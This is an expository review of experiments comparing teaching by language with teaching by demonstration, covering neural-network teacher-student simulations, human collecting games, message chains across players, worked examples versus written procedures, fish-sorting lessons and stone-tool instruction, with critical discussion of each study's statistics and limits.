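English speakers start the game already sharing thousands of words. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) asked whether telling would still have an advantage without a shared vocabulary. This is difficult to test on people, who quickly fall back on familiar concepts even when the task is abstract, so the researchers used small neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step until the program does its task well. These networks began with no code for communicating and had to develop one.

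One network was the teacher and the other the student. Each colour and each shape had a value, and an object's value was the sum of the two. For instance, red might be worth 6, blue 0 and green −6, while circles are worth 3, squares 0 and triangles −3. A red triangle would then be worth 3. The teacher received the colour and shape values and sent the student a message. The student then saw three objects, which the teacher had not seen, and chose one. Both networks earned the value of the chosen object.

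The teacher didn't know which three objects the student would face, so "pick the one on the left" would not have helped. The message had to prepare the student for many possible choices.

Yu and colleagues compared two types of message. In the telling condition, the teacher sent a string of symbols from a vocabulary of 80, none of which meant anything at the start. In the showing condition, the teacher sent one or more examples, each containing three objects with the teacher's choice marked. With the values above, an example could contain a red triangle, a blue square and a green circle, with the red triangle marked.

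The researchers trained both networks together over 128,000 games, so the teacher's messages and the student's interpretation of them developed side by side. They held out a fifth of the possible value assignments to test the pair. They rescaled the student's reward so that 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always choosing the best object.

### When did the invented code beat examples?

In their first experiment, Yu and colleagues used four colours and four shapes and varied how much the teacher could send. Longer messages helped up to about ten symbols. When the teacher selected the examples, adding more stopped helping after about two. Randomly selected examples were worse, but adding more kept helping. Telling and selected examples did about equally well when the teacher could send only a little, but telling did better when the teacher could send more.

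Telling conveyed more than showing even though it had fewer possible messages. Five symbols allow about 3.3 billion strings, while five examples allow about 450 billion combinations, even ignoring their order. Signals that the student can learn to interpret are evidently more useful than a large number of distinct signals.

The second experiment varied the difficulty by raising the number of colours and the number of shapes from three to six. The teacher could send ten symbols or two examples. As the table shows, the number of possible value assignments rises steeply with the number of colours and shapes. The last column gives the average number of games that each pair of networks played with the same assignment, which is the 128,000 training games divided by the number of assignments used in training.

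| Colours and shapes | Kinds of object | Possible value assignments | Possible sets of three objects | Training games per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 9 | 36 | 84 | about 4,400 |
| 4 of each | 16 | 576 | 560 | about 280 |
| 5 of each | 25 | 14,400 | 2,300 | about 11 |
| 6 of each | 36 | 518,400 | 7,140 | about 0.3 |

When each feature had three values, telling and showing did about equally well on the assignments from training, but showing did better on new assignments. With four or more values, telling overtook showing. The results of telling were similar with four and five values and dipped slightly with six, while the results of showing fell as the task grew. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible examples grows rapidly as features gain values, while the number of useful general statements, such as "red is good", grows much more slowly.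 They report that the pattern held when they changed the number of symbols and examples.

The advantage of examples in the smallest task may simply reflect overfitting: the telling networks had learned a code that suited the training cases too closely to work on others. With about 29 assignments, each seen thousands of times, they could use something like a separate message for each one, which wouldn't help with a new assignment. With hundreds of assignments, memorizing is harder and a general code is more useful. Adding colours and shapes therefore made the training more varied as well as the task harder, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two changes helped telling catch up.

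### What happened with less competent teachers?

In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues made teachers less competent by training them on fewer of the possible value assignments, from 70% down to 5%. The student taught by showing did worse as the teacher's training was reduced, with a large drop at around 20%, and did no better than chance at 5%. The student taught by telling also did worse, but still chose well above chance at 5%.

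In one run at that level, the telling teacher used only two different messages, so each had to cover a broad group of assignments with something in common. Such coarse messages can still work for assignments not seen in training, because a new assignment will usually resemble one group more than the other. The showing teacher used many more distinct signals, including several it had never sent in training, and the student had no experience interpreting those.

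The researchers also examined two messages from a telling teacher with more training. One tended to go with assignments that gave high values to green, squares and pentagons, and the other with assignments that gave high values to red, blue, squares and circles. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the messages conveyed which features were relatively good, but not their exact values. The tendencies are slight, however. On a scale from −6 to 6, green averaged 0.50 under the first message and red averaged 0.14 under the second. The sample is also only two messages from one teacher, so it is weak evidence for what a whole code means.

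"Less competent" also has an unusual meaning here. These teachers and the students they trained with had less practice communicating about different assignments, but the teachers always received the correct values for the current game. By contrast, a human teacher with a half-right idea of the rule may confidently state something false, and her learner may believe it about every object it covers.

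### What can such networks show about people?

The simulations help with the problem that the human experiments left open. In the experiments by Sumers and colleagues, teachers had plenty of words, but hidden features kept them from knowing the rule. The teacher networks had the full values of every colour and shape but no words to express them. Telling still did better than showing in all but the simplest task, so its advantage doesn't strictly require an existing vocabulary. However, both networks received descriptions of the objects in the same colours and shapes, so the simulations give no reason to think that telling could work without shared features.

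Yu and colleagues also argue that the results make it more plausible that language spread as a way of teaching because it so easily comes to convey complex information. That is a large inference from networks that learned so differently from people. The training method traced each success or failure back through the student into the teacher, so it used the student's internal workings to adjust the teacher's messages. People who are developing a code can see only each other's behaviour, and they don't get the 128,000 attempts that the networks had.

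Showing is artificial in the simulations too. A person who watches someone pick up a pink circle assumes that she wanted it and asks why. The student networks did not start with this assumption and had to learn from rewards what an example implied, much as they learned what the symbols implied. An example could therefore take on an arbitrary meaning. If the teacher always presented the same three objects when red was valuable, the student could learn to prefer red even if none of the three was red. Human demonstrations are easier to understand at first sight but rarely carry such private meanings, so the gap between telling and showing may be larger or smaller in the simulations than among humans.

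Yu and colleagues are right to treat their results partly as predictions to test on people. One prediction is that showing should work better than telling for very simple tasks when the partners share no conventions. The human data so far don't bear on this directly. In the first experiment of the 2023 study, telling was slightly ahead even for the simplest rules, but those teachers could write "pink" and know that their partner would understand. A fair test would give two people unfamiliar symbols and a one-feature rule, and see whether they can agree on what the symbols mean before a third person learns, just by watching someone play, to pick the right objects.

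## Do told and shown learners come away with the same knowledge?

In the 2020 game, learners whose teachers could see the colours and shapes scored about the same with messages as with replays. Because a score doesn't show which objects a learner thinks are valuable, Sumers and colleagues also estimated this from what learners did in the last three rounds. They found that learners who got messages and learners who got replays had ended up with different ideas of what to collect.

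### Working out values from choices

The researchers worked backwards from the learners' behaviour, much as in inverse reinforcement learning. They described what an object x is worth to a learner with the same kind of weighted sum as a reward function:

U(x) = φ(x)·θ

Here θ lists the weight this learner gives each of the nineteen colours, shapes and combinations in φ(x). A pink circle has three of these features: "pink", "circle" and "pink circle".

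The model covers both of the learner's choices, first of a cluster and then of objects. Once at a cluster, he picks up object x with the probability:

p(x) = e^U(x) / (1 + e^U(x))

He therefore picks up an object with a value of 0 half of the time, one with a value of 2 about 88% of the time, and one with a value of −2 about 12% of the time. The value of a whole cluster c depends on what he expects to pick up there:

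U(c) = Σ U(x) p(x)

The sum covers the five objects in the cluster, and the probability of visiting the cluster is proportional to e^U(c). Bad objects lower the sum only slightly because the learner can leave them alone. An object with a value of 2 adds about 1.76, while one with a value of −2 subtracts only about 0.24.

There are nineteen weights but only twelve kinds of object, so many sets of weights fit the same behaviour equally well. For example, a learner who gives every circle a value of 2 could have a single weight of 2 on "circle", or a weight of 2 on each of the four coloured circles. Sumers and colleagues assumed that people use only a few features, so they gave each weight a prior probability proportional to e^(−|θ|). Under this prior, the single weight is about 400 times as likely as the four separate ones (e^8 / e^2). They then searched for the weights that best fitted both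 the learner's choices and the prior.

The resulting weights summarize what a learner did, but the learner may have thought about the objects differently. Each learner also chose a cluster only three times and an object at most fifteen times, so the individual estimates are rough. Comparisons between groups are more reliable because they average over many learners.

### Circles or pink circles?

The researchers compared the learners with people who had played alone and seen the values directly. In the table, "pink" means the colour of the most valuable circles, whether that was pink or yellow.

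| Feature | How learners weighted it |
|---|---|
| Pink | Slightly positive in every group, although people who saw the values showed no preference for it |
| Circle | Too low in every group, but higher with showing than with telling |
| Pink circle | About right only with telling by a teacher who saw the colours and shapes |

The weak preference for pink is probably an overgeneralization from pink circles, because pink triangles were worth nothing.

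Averaged over both views, learners taught by showing gave "circle" 0.37 more weight than learners taught by telling (p < .01). In the model, this multiplies the odds of picking up a circle by about 1.45. For "pink circle", the regression implies that hiding the features from the teacher lowered the weight by about 0.65 with telling and 0.07 with showing. These effects differ by 0.58, with a standard error of 0.24, so the difference is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

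The lessons themselves would explain this pattern. A demonstrator who plays well collects every circle in her cluster, so her partner sees that circles are good. If she picks up three circles and scores 18, he can't tell that two were worth 8 each and one was worth 2. A teacher who writes can single out the pink circles, but she may never mention the rest. Sumers and colleagues describe the knowledge learners gained from demonstrations as more complete but less precise.

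Two learners can get the same score and still know different things. Suppose one knows only that pink circles are good, and the other knows only that circles are good. Each takes only the objects he believes are good and goes where he can collect the most of them. Pink circles are worth 8 points, white circles 4 and cyan circles 2, while taking a square loses points.

| The two clusters on offer | Score of the learner who knows "pink circles" | Score of the learner who knows "circles" |
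|---|---|---|
| Two pink circles, or four white circles | 16 | 16 |
| Two pink circles, or four cyan circles | 16 | 8 |
| Four white circles, or four white squares | 0 | 16 |

The first choice doesn't distinguish between these learners. The second favours the precise rule, and the third favours the broad one. An average over many maps would therefore depend on which objects the experimenter put on them, and could be equal for both. The 2020 study did not separately test learners on new kinds of map, so the prediction that shown learners would do better where there are no pink circles remains untested.

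### Does a rule survive being put into words?

Chopra and colleagues compared the two kinds of knowledge by having one person learn a rule from examples and explain it to someone else, then testing both people on the same new cases. They used drawings of imaginary species of flowers, bugs, birds, fish and trees.

The teacher clicked on 50 drawings to find out which creatures belonged to the species. She then explained the species to a student in a chatroom, where he could ask questions. Finally, without access to the chat, both marked which of 50 new creatures belonged. Each pair did this for five species and earned a bonus based on both players' scores.

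The researchers used 50 rules. The simplest depended on one feature, such as "bugs without wings", and others combined features, such as "flowers with purple petals or thorns". They recruited 224 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded 11 pairs, mostly because a member wasn't a native English speaker or hadn't really taken part.

Students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, with a 95% credible interval from 2.7 to 8.2 points. Pairs also spent an average of 57 seconds less writing about a species than the teacher had spent studying it, although this may be partly because the teacher had to make 50 clicks.

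This comparison somewhat favours words, because the student learned from a partner who wanted to help, while the teacher learned from examples that a computer picked largely at random. A demonstrator could have chosen more informative ones. The student could also ask about anything unclear, and 1,751 of the 2,763 messages about the species came in the back-and-forth after the teacher's first explanation.

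Teachers and students were similarly accurate, but on average they disagreed about 11.1 of the 50 creatures. One of them had to be right each time, and the teacher got about 2.7 more creatures right overall, so the teacher must have been right in about 6.9 of these cases and the student in about 4.2. For a few species, students were right where their teachers were wrong because some teachers had explained the rule properly and then did badly on the test themselves.

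Even so, students picked up some of their own teacher's mistakes. Their answers differed from their own teacher's on 11.1 creatures, from those of other teachers of the same rule on 13.5, and from those of teachers chosen at random from the whole experiment on 19.9. Chopra and colleagues conclude that language can convey a concept as the teacher understands it, even if she has learned the wrong thing. The gap between 11.1 and 13.5 supports this, but it is small, and most of the resemblance between teacher and student comes from working on the same rule.

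### How words produce a different rule

In the pairs that lost the most knowledge between teacher and student, the teacher often didn't use the obvious word. One described the wingless bugs as "like a worm" with a straightened body, and another described thorns as "sharp edge branches". The student has to guess which feature the teacher means, and may settle on the shape of the bug's body without ever considering the wings.

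A teacher can also use the right words and still convey too broad a rule. The most common type of message was a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all" or "most". For example, one teacher wrote "they have saber teeth". Suppose the species consists of creatures with both saber teeth and long whiskers. The sentence is true of every member, but it leaves open whether saber teeth are enough for membership. A student who treats it as the whole rule will also include creatures with saber teeth and short whiskers.

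Teachers seem to have adapted to some of these problems. They used generics in 35% of their messages about the species when the rule had one feature, but in only 21% when it had the form "this feature or that one". Their use of quantifiers such as "some" and "all" was 21% for the first kind of rule and 26% for the second. This makes sense because a generic such as "they have thorns" is misleading if half of the species has purple petals instead. Chopra and colleagues didn't count how often students ended up with rules that were too broad, so the experiment shows how this error can arise but not how common it is.

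Learners taught by showing seem to make different mistakes from those taught by telling. On the 2023 exit survey, their answers tended to fit a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this was weak. Where the examples leave the rule unclear, a shown learner falls back on his own preference for simple rules, while a told learner relies on his reading of whatever the teacher's words leave unclear. Both may come to believe that pink is good when only pink circles are, the shown learner because he never saw a pink square and the told learner because his teacher wrote "pink" and assumed the rest was obvious.

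### Passing messages down a chain

Real tasks involve more than sorting objects, and people who teach them often know only part of what matters. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) tested whether written messages could pass on this partial knowledge. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight, and each person played ten simple video games with two lives per game. Coloured blocks stood for enemies, tools and goals, and players had to discover what each block did.

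After each game, the player left a message for the next person in the chain. The text box already contained the message the player had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. Players' bonuses depended partly on how well the next person did, so they had a reason to be helpful.

The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. The number rose by about 1.5 levels with each later position in the chain (standard error 0.42), so the eighth player would complete between 10 and 11 more levels than the first if the increase was steady. Later players also needed fewer key presses to win a level. The median message grew from two sentences to six.

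The researchers compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had learned the games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average solo player, in about the same number of lives. The chains were also slow to learn the games that solo players learned slowly, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of learning curves. A player who had read the messages and used up two lives could therefore do about as well as someone who had used up many more lives learning alone.

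This suggests that words conveyed most of what mattered from all that experience, but it doesn't prove that the two kinds of player knew the same things. Tessler and colleagues measured progress in the game and did not ask players what each block did. The solo players also came from a different website and may have taken more risks because they had unlimited lives.

In some games, a player failed the first level right after someone in the same chain had completed every level. This was probably because some players were less skilled with the keyboard, and reading a message can't change that. The next player often recovered completely because the old message was still in the text box. If the struggling player had passed on a replay instead, the next person would have seen only the failed attempt. Spoken advice might also be lost more easily than text, since someone has to remember and repeat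 it. The study had no group that passed on demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether replays of good games would have worked as well.

Concrete statements in a message about how the game works or what to do predicted the next player's progress. The length of the message made no difference once the researchers accounted for such statements, and statements of ignorance or personal experience had no clear effect. The effect sizes are approximate because a language model sorted the sentences into these categories with only 78.5% accuracy.

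### When the message is wrong

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) used similar games to study how people combine advice with what they find out for themselves. The study analysed 120 players in three groups of 40. One group received no advice, one read messages from earlier human players and one read messages from a computer model. Each person played five of the ten games.

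Human advice reduced the median number of lives people needed from 4 to 2.25. It helped least in games that depend on quick reactions and precise movements, much as keyboard skill had limited the chains. In four of the games, players who read about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. But 11% of the messages contained errors.

The computer model treats a message and the player's own experience as two kinds of evidence about the rules of the game:

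P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a candidate set of rules, which the researchers call a theory. E is what has happened in the game so far, and L is the message. P(T) is higher for theories with fewer rules. P(E | T) is the probability of these events if the theory is true, which the model estimates by simulating the game. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the theory would write this message.

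The formula shows why false warnings can be hard to correct. Suppose a player initially thinks green blocks are as likely to be deadly as harmless, then reads a warning that is nine times as likely to come from someone who believes they are deadly as from someone who believes they are harmless. He now puts the odds that they are deadly at nine to one. Touching a green block and surviving would show him at once that the warning was false, but if he avoids them, everything he experiences is equally likely under both theories, so the odds stay at nine to one however long he plays.

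In one game, green blocks were harmless, but a human player and a computer player who had both read a false warning about them avoided them completely for the first three episodes. Other players touched them about five times on average in the same period. This is only one message and one human reader, but Colas and colleagues connect it with a 2011 finding in developmental psychology, by Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues, that instruction can limit children's exploration.

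A learner who wrongly believes that something is good finds out sooner than one who wrongly believes it is bad, because he collects it and loses points. This applies to both telling and showing, since a learner who sees his teacher avoid green blocks may conclude that she has a good reason and avoid them too. But such errors are easier to pass on in words, because a teacher can sound just as confident when she warns about a danger she has never tested.

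A true message can also mislead by leaving things out, because the reader may assume it is complete. Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten computer players, each with two lives. Performance usually rose from one player to the next, but in one game it sometimes fell again. Players can win that game either by eliminating attackers or by repairing the bases they damage. The messages described only one of these strategies, which steered later players away from the other.

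What a reader learns from a message also depends on the reader. The computer players learned less from human messages than from the model's messages, even when the model based its messages on human players' games. Human messages contained analogies, such as "orange is like terminator", and advice, such as looking for safe patterns, that people could use but the model couldn't interpret well. For human readers, the difference between human and computer messages was small and could be due to chance (p = .26).

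### What if an example contradicts the instructions?

Most learners discussed so far had either words or examples. In *Do written instructions need examples?* (1986), LeFevre and Dixon gave participants written instructions for solving inductive reasoning problems, which require finding the pattern behind a set of items, together with an example that followed a different procedure. Reed and Bolstad (1991), in *Use of Examples and Procedures in Problem Solving*, report that most participants in LeFevre and Dixon's six experiments consistently followed the example and disregarded the instructions.

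This suggests that a clear sentence may not settle what a learner believes. In the collecting games, no demonstration contradicted the messages. If a teacher writes that only pink circles are worth taking but then picks up every circle, her partner may well follow what she does. However, the source people rely on in a conflict may not be the one that conveys more. Readers may find an example easier to follow, or assume that a mistake is more likely in the text than in the example.

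Relying on the example becomes costly when the next problem is different. Reed and Bolstad examined this with 65 algebra students and problems about two people sharing a job. For instance, if Ann can type a manuscript in 10 hours and Florence can type it in 5, how long will they need together? The general equation is:

rate₁ × time₁ + rate₂ × time₂ = tasks

The equation here is h/10 + h/5 = 1, which gives 3 hours and 20 minutes. If Florence works an hour longer than Ann, Florence's time changes from h to h + 1, and copying the first solution gives the wrong answer.

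One group of students studied a worked example, another studied written procedures for finding each value in the equation, and a third studied both. They then wrote equations for eight problems with their materials in front of them. Overall, students got 34% of the equations right with only the example and 15% with only the procedures. The table gives the averages for problems that differed from the example in one or two ways.

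| Changes from the example | Correct with the example | Correct with the procedures |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 19% |
| Two | 18% | 17% |

The example was half as useful after the second change, while the procedures were about equally useful on both kinds of problem. With only 21 or 22 students in each group, the differences among the groups on changed problems were not statistically significant.

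Reed and Bolstad attribute the low scores to the number of steps. They estimated that a student could correctly copy a value from the example 96% of the time but apply a written procedure only 65% of the time. An equation needs five values, so the chance of getting all of them right on an unchanged problem is 0.96⁵, or 82%, with the example, and 0.65⁵, or 12%, with the procedures. The estimates are too high for single values, since students with only the procedures got 46% of them right, but they match the pattern across problems well.

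A told learner may therefore have a rule that covers every case and still fail because he can't carry it out. This was less of a problem in the collecting games, where applying "pink circles are good" takes one glance. Longer procedures are easier to misread, particularly if they are general enough to cover many situations. *The Interaction of Principles and Examples in Instructions*, a study of people learning to edit text on a computer, suggests that stating the reason for a step helps. The reason helped people get started with general instructions when they had no example, or had one that didn't match their first task, possibly because they could use it to work out which reading of the instructions made sense.

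## When does showing do as well or better?

Showing does about as well as telling when the rule is simple and the teacher can make her own examples. In the collecting games, demonstrators had to use whatever objects were on the map, and learners saw each choice only briefly. In three experiments that Moskvichev ran with Roman Tikhonov and Mark Steyvers, teachers designed their examples and students could study them for as long as they liked (*Language-Based Learning*, 2022). The first experiment appears to use the same participants as the 2019 paper by Moskvichev and colleagues.

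### Teaching people to sort fish

Participants learned to sort drawings of fish into two types, A and B. The fish differed in mouth opening, back fin height, tail size and belly colour, each with nine grades. A rule might be that fish with a tall back fin are type B.

Each teacher studied 30 labelled fish and then sorted 30 new ones. She had five chances to get at least 85% right, and went on to teach only if she did. She then prepared three lessons for different students: one in words, one in examples, and one that could combine the two. To make an example, she set the features of a fish with sliders and labelled it A or B. Each student studied one lesson and then sorted 30 fish.

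Moskvichev varied the difficulty in three ways. Some rules used one feature and others used two, joined by "and". Two to four features varied across the fish, so a student might have to ignore up to three of them. The two types of fish could also be clearly distinct or close together. For example, if the rule was about the mouth, the widest mouth in one type could be almost as wide as the narrowest in the other.

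| Experiment | Teachers | Students | Rules | Limit on each lesson | Median accuracy of all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 171 | One or two features | None | 93% |
| 2 | 113 | 316 | One feature | None | 83% |
| 3 | 71 | 291 | One feature | 10 words or 2 examples | 87% |

These numbers exclude people who didn't follow the instructions and teachers who never reached 85%. In the first experiment, that threshold excluded 40 of the 169 people recruited as teachers, so the lessons came from people who had mastered the rule. The second experiment was harder in one respect, because when the two types were close, every fish lay near the boundary between them.

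### What happened without limits?

In the first experiment, the median student scored 97% with examples alone, 97% with both words and examples, and 90% with words alone. But the bottom quarter of students scored 68% or less with either words or examples alone, compared with 80% or less with both.

Moskvichev's regressions suggest that words and examples were about equally good and that the combination was better than either. In the second experiment, the odds of a correct answer with both were about 1.6 times the odds with words alone (p = .006) and about 1.7 times the odds with examples alone (p = .002). The estimates from the first experiment were similar but less certain, and became weaker still when Moskvichev allowed for how well each student's teacher had learned the rule.

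This near-equality fits the results of the collecting games. The rules about fish had a Boolean complexity of only 1 or 2, and in the games telling was barely ahead for rules of complexity 1. Many students also scored close to 100%, which left little room for one channel to beat the other. Students found two-feature rules much harder than one-feature rules (a median of 77%, against 97%), so rules as complex as the hardest ones in the games might have produced a larger difference between the channels.

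The sliders helped too. Suppose fish with a back fin of grade 6 or higher are type B. A teacher can use the sliders to make two fish that are identical except that one has a grade 5 fin and the other a grade 6 fin, and label them A and B. A student who expects a rule about one feature can learn from this pair which feature matters and exactly where the boundary is.

Teachers didn't expect examples to work as well as they did. In *Teaching Perceptual Categories* (Tikhonov and Moskvichev, 2019), teachers' average predictions of student accuracy were 87% for teaching with words, 83% with examples and 92% with both. The actual medians were 90%, 95% and 97% in the analysis that excluded fewer students. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but teachers expected words to work better than examples, while the median score was higher with examples. In the collecting games, by contrast,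 demonstrators found the task easy while their partners struggled. Building an example from scratch may make a teacher think harder about what a student could misread in it.

### Why did the combination do best?

One explanation is that words and examples convey different parts of a rule. A teacher can write that the fin matters, then use two fish to show how tall a "tall" fin is. Another explanation is that students who got both had more to learn from. When teachers could use both, they wrote an average of 28.37 words and made 4.28 examples, which is 81% of the words in a words-only lesson and 88% of the examples in an examples-only lesson.

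Moskvichev thinks the extra material is the less likely reason, because longer lessons did not lead to higher scores once he allowed for the difficulty of the task. Teachers could also have written more in the words-only lesson if they had thought it would help. But a teacher who was unsure of the rule, or bad at explaining it, may have written more to compensate, which would hide any benefit of length.

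A fairer test would give every teacher the same total allowance and let some of them divide it between words and examples. The third experiment limited the length of lessons but left out those that combined the two, because Moskvichev would have had to explain to participants how many words an example counted for. The experiments therefore support giving a student both words and examples, but they don't support cutting one to make room for the other.

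### How many words is a picture worth?

The number in the title of the 2019 paper, *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, comes from lessons that used only words or only examples. Teachers wrote an average of 34.86 words in the word-only lessons and made an average of 4.86 examples in the example-only lessons. Students did about equally well with both, so each example conveyed as much as 34.86 / 4.86 = 7.17 words.

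The ratio of words to examples depends on the rule. Teachers wrote a median of 23 words for a one-feature rule and 42.5 for a two-feature rule, but made a median of four examples for both. An example was therefore worth about 6 words for a one-feature rule and 11 for a two-feature rule.

It also reflects how much teachers chose to produce, which was probably more than their students needed. The third experiment limited teachers to ten words or two examples, and the median student did no worse than in the second experiment, which had no limits (87% against 83%). The two experiments used different people and slightly different conditions, but students seem not to have needed most of a 35-word explanation of a one-feature rule.

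### Language as a noisy channel

The model in which Moskvichev and colleagues treat an explanation as a noisy transmission also suggests why words and examples might complement each other. If the teacher sends rule s, the student receives rule r with this probability:

P(r received | s sent) ∝ e^(η·σ)

Here σ is the correlation between the answers that the two rules give. It is 1 if they sort every fish the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always disagree. η is the teacher's verbal effort, and higher values favour rules that agree closely with the intended one.

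Suppose the student receives one of three rules: the intended one, a similar one with σ = 0.9, or an unrelated one with σ = 0. At η = 5, their weights are e^5 = 148.4, e^4.5 = 90.0 and e^0 = 1. Dividing each by the total of 239.4 gives the probabilities in the middle column.

| Rule received | No effort (η = 0) | η = 5 | η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (σ = 1) | 33% | 62% | 95% |
| Similar (σ = 0.9) | 33% | 38% | 5% |
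| Unrelated (σ = 0) | 33% | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

A modest effort nearly eliminates the unrelated rule but leaves a good chance of confusion with the similar one. The similar rule is e^(−η(1 − σ)) times as likely as the intended one, so its relative likelihood depends on effort multiplied by disagreement. If a rule disagrees with the intended one a tenth as much, the teacher needs ten times the effort to rule it out equally well. In this model, words convey the general idea of a category but leave its exact boundary unclear.

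The blur usually lowers accuracy only slightly. If both rules put half of the fish in each type, a correlation of 0.9 means they agree on 95% of the fish. A student who learns the similar rule will still sort 95% correctly, unless the test has unusually many borderline cases.

Now suppose the teacher follows her explanation with a single borderline fish, which the similar rule misclassifies and the other two classify correctly. The fish rules out the similar rule, and the explanation has already made the unrelated one very unlikely, so the student's belief in the intended rule rises from 62% to over 99%. With the fish alone, a student who started out thinking all three rules equally likely would give the intended rule and the unrelated one 50% each.

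Moskvichev and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. In some simulated situations, students reached the highest possible accuracy with words and examples together, but only 53% with words alone and 76% with examples alone. The model's teacher picks examples one at a time, each to suit what the student has already seen, which keeps the simulations manageable. Four features with nine grades each give 6,561 possible fish, so planning three examples at once would mean comparing about 280 billion sequences.

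The model is less convincing about which mistakes people make. It measures the similarity of two rules by how they sort the fish, not by how alike their descriptions sound. But a description such as "like a worm" for wingless bugs, from the experiment by Chopra and colleagues, makes it easy to confuse one feature with another, a mistake that is very unlikely under the model at any reasonable effort.

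### Extra features and close categories

If words convey the gist but leave the boundary vague, they should work well when many features vary and badly when the two types are close together. Examples should do the opposite. Moskvichev and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2019, but their evidence was how much material teachers produced. Teachers made about 20% more examples for each additional feature that varied, with no clear change in the length of their text. When the types were close together, they wrote about 25% more, with no clear change in the number of examples.

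The medians that Moskvichev later gave for the first experiment show this pattern less clearly. Teachers wrote a median of 26 words when two features varied and 34 when four did, while the median number of examples stayed at four. Teachers' output is also an indirect measure, because a teacher may write more just because she expects trouble. The students' scores are more direct evidence, and in the first two experiments they showed no sign that extra features or close types harmed one channel more than the other.

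The third experiment limited teachers to ten words or two examples, so they could no longer compensate. This constrained the writers more, because in the easiest condition the typical number of examples was already two, while the typical text had 21.5 words and only one teacher had succeeded with as few as ten.

The students fell into two groups, one that did well and one that was guessing. Moskvichev therefore estimated separately how likely a student was to get the point of the lesson and how accurately he then sorted the fish. The table gives 95% credible intervals for the average change, in percentage points. (Moskvichev's own figures add up the changes in two conditions, so these are half as large.)

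| | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Four features vary instead of two** | | |
| Chance of getting the point | −20 to +11 | −31 to +1 |
| Accuracy after getting it | −2 to +3 | 0 to +5 |
| **Types are close instead of distinct** | | |
| Chance of getting the point | −25 to +6 | −29 to +2 |
| Accuracy after getting it | −11 to −6 | −10 to −5 |

Extra features probably made a lesson of two examples more likely to fail. If the two fish differ in several ways, the student can't tell which difference matters, but if he reads a sentence about the belly, he knows to ignore everything else. The evidence is weaker than the news summary *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* implies by calling talking "more reliable" under limits. The intervals for words and examples overlap a lot, and both are compatible with a drop of 15 points.

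The prediction about close types failed. Once students had understood the point, closeness reduced their accuracy by about 8 points when they were taught with words and 7 when they were taught with examples. Knowing exactly where the boundary is may not help students much if they can't see which side of it a fish is on.

### When the rule is hard to put into words

Moskvichev used only rules that fit easily into a sentence, and he notes that this may have favoured words. In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) compared one such rule with one that is very hard to put into words. They asked 58 students to sort discs whose stripes differed in thickness and tilt. For some students, type A discs had stripes that were "thick and tilted", and for others, type A discs had stripes that were "more thick than tilted".

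The second rule is just as short and is easy to state mathematically. But thickness and tilt have no common unit, so someone looking at a disc has no obvious way to judge whether it is more thick than tilted.

All the students sorted 600 discs and learned after each one whether they had been right. About half also heard the rule beforehand and saw a reminder of it after every mistake. The table gives the students' accuracy in the last 50 trials.

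| Rule | Told the rule | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Thick and tilted | 82% | 65% |
| More thick than tilted | 80% | 80% |

Hearing the first rule, which is easy to state, raised accuracy by 17 points. Hearing the second made no difference, and students who had only the examples learned the second rule better than the first. By the end, 13 of the 14 students who had heard the "thick and tilted" rule were sorting by a rule of that form, compared with 3 of the 13 who hadn't.

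The experiment measured what words add to a large number of examples, so it doesn't compare telling alone with showing alone. It was also small. Rosedahl and colleagues planned for 104 participants but had to stop early because of the pandemic. For the second rule, their data favour "no difference" by about four to one, but are also consistent with a moderate benefit or harm from the instructions. A better explanation might have helped, such as one that gave students a disc on the boundary to compare others with.

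This matters for teaching values because many reward functions are like the second rule. A weighted sum of features trades one quantity off against another. Someone who wants a robot to keep a mug away from a laptop without making long detours may know which path she would choose but be unable to say how many centimetres of detour an extra centimetre of distance is worth. The collecting games didn't involve such trade-offs because an object was either pink or not. Their results are therefore weak evidence about values that depend on precise trade-offs, and showing may do better for those values.

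### Learning to make stone tools

Experiments on making stone tools have had mixed results, although showing might be expected to have its greatest advantage in physical skills. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, taught thirty beginners a technique called the alternating method. The toolmaker strikes a flake off a stone, turns the stone over, and uses the scar it left as the surface for the next blow.

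The beginners worked in three groups of ten. One group could only imitate the expert, one also saw him gesture, and one got spoken instruction. They worked beside the expert in the first phase and alone in the second. Everyone started with blanks of the same shape and size, since the shape of a stone strongly affects what people make from it. Lombao and colleagues then fitted the flakes back onto the stones to work out the order in which each person had removed them.

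| Group | Flakes made by the alternating method, beside the expert | The same, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6% | 2% |
| Gestures | 59% | 5% |
| Speech | 80% | 53% |

The expert reached 93%. Beginners taught with gestures did well while he was there but retained almost nothing once he had gone, apparently because they had been following his lead one blow at a time. A test in his presence would have greatly overstated what they had learned.

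Speech clearly taught the most in this experiment, but the people who got it had also worked beside the expert, so they were shown the task as well as told about it. Speech was best at conveying the rule of turning the stone over and striking the fresh scar. This rule is easy to say but hard to spot in a series of fast movements, much like a rule about two features in the collecting games.

Lombao and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge from the physical know-how to carry it out, where the advantage of speech was less clear. All three groups produced about 350 flakes, but the group that only imitated needed 3,041 blows, the gesture group 1,744 and the speech group 1,369. The speech group removed more stone per blow than the gesture group, but with ten people in each, the difference could be due to chance (p = .07).

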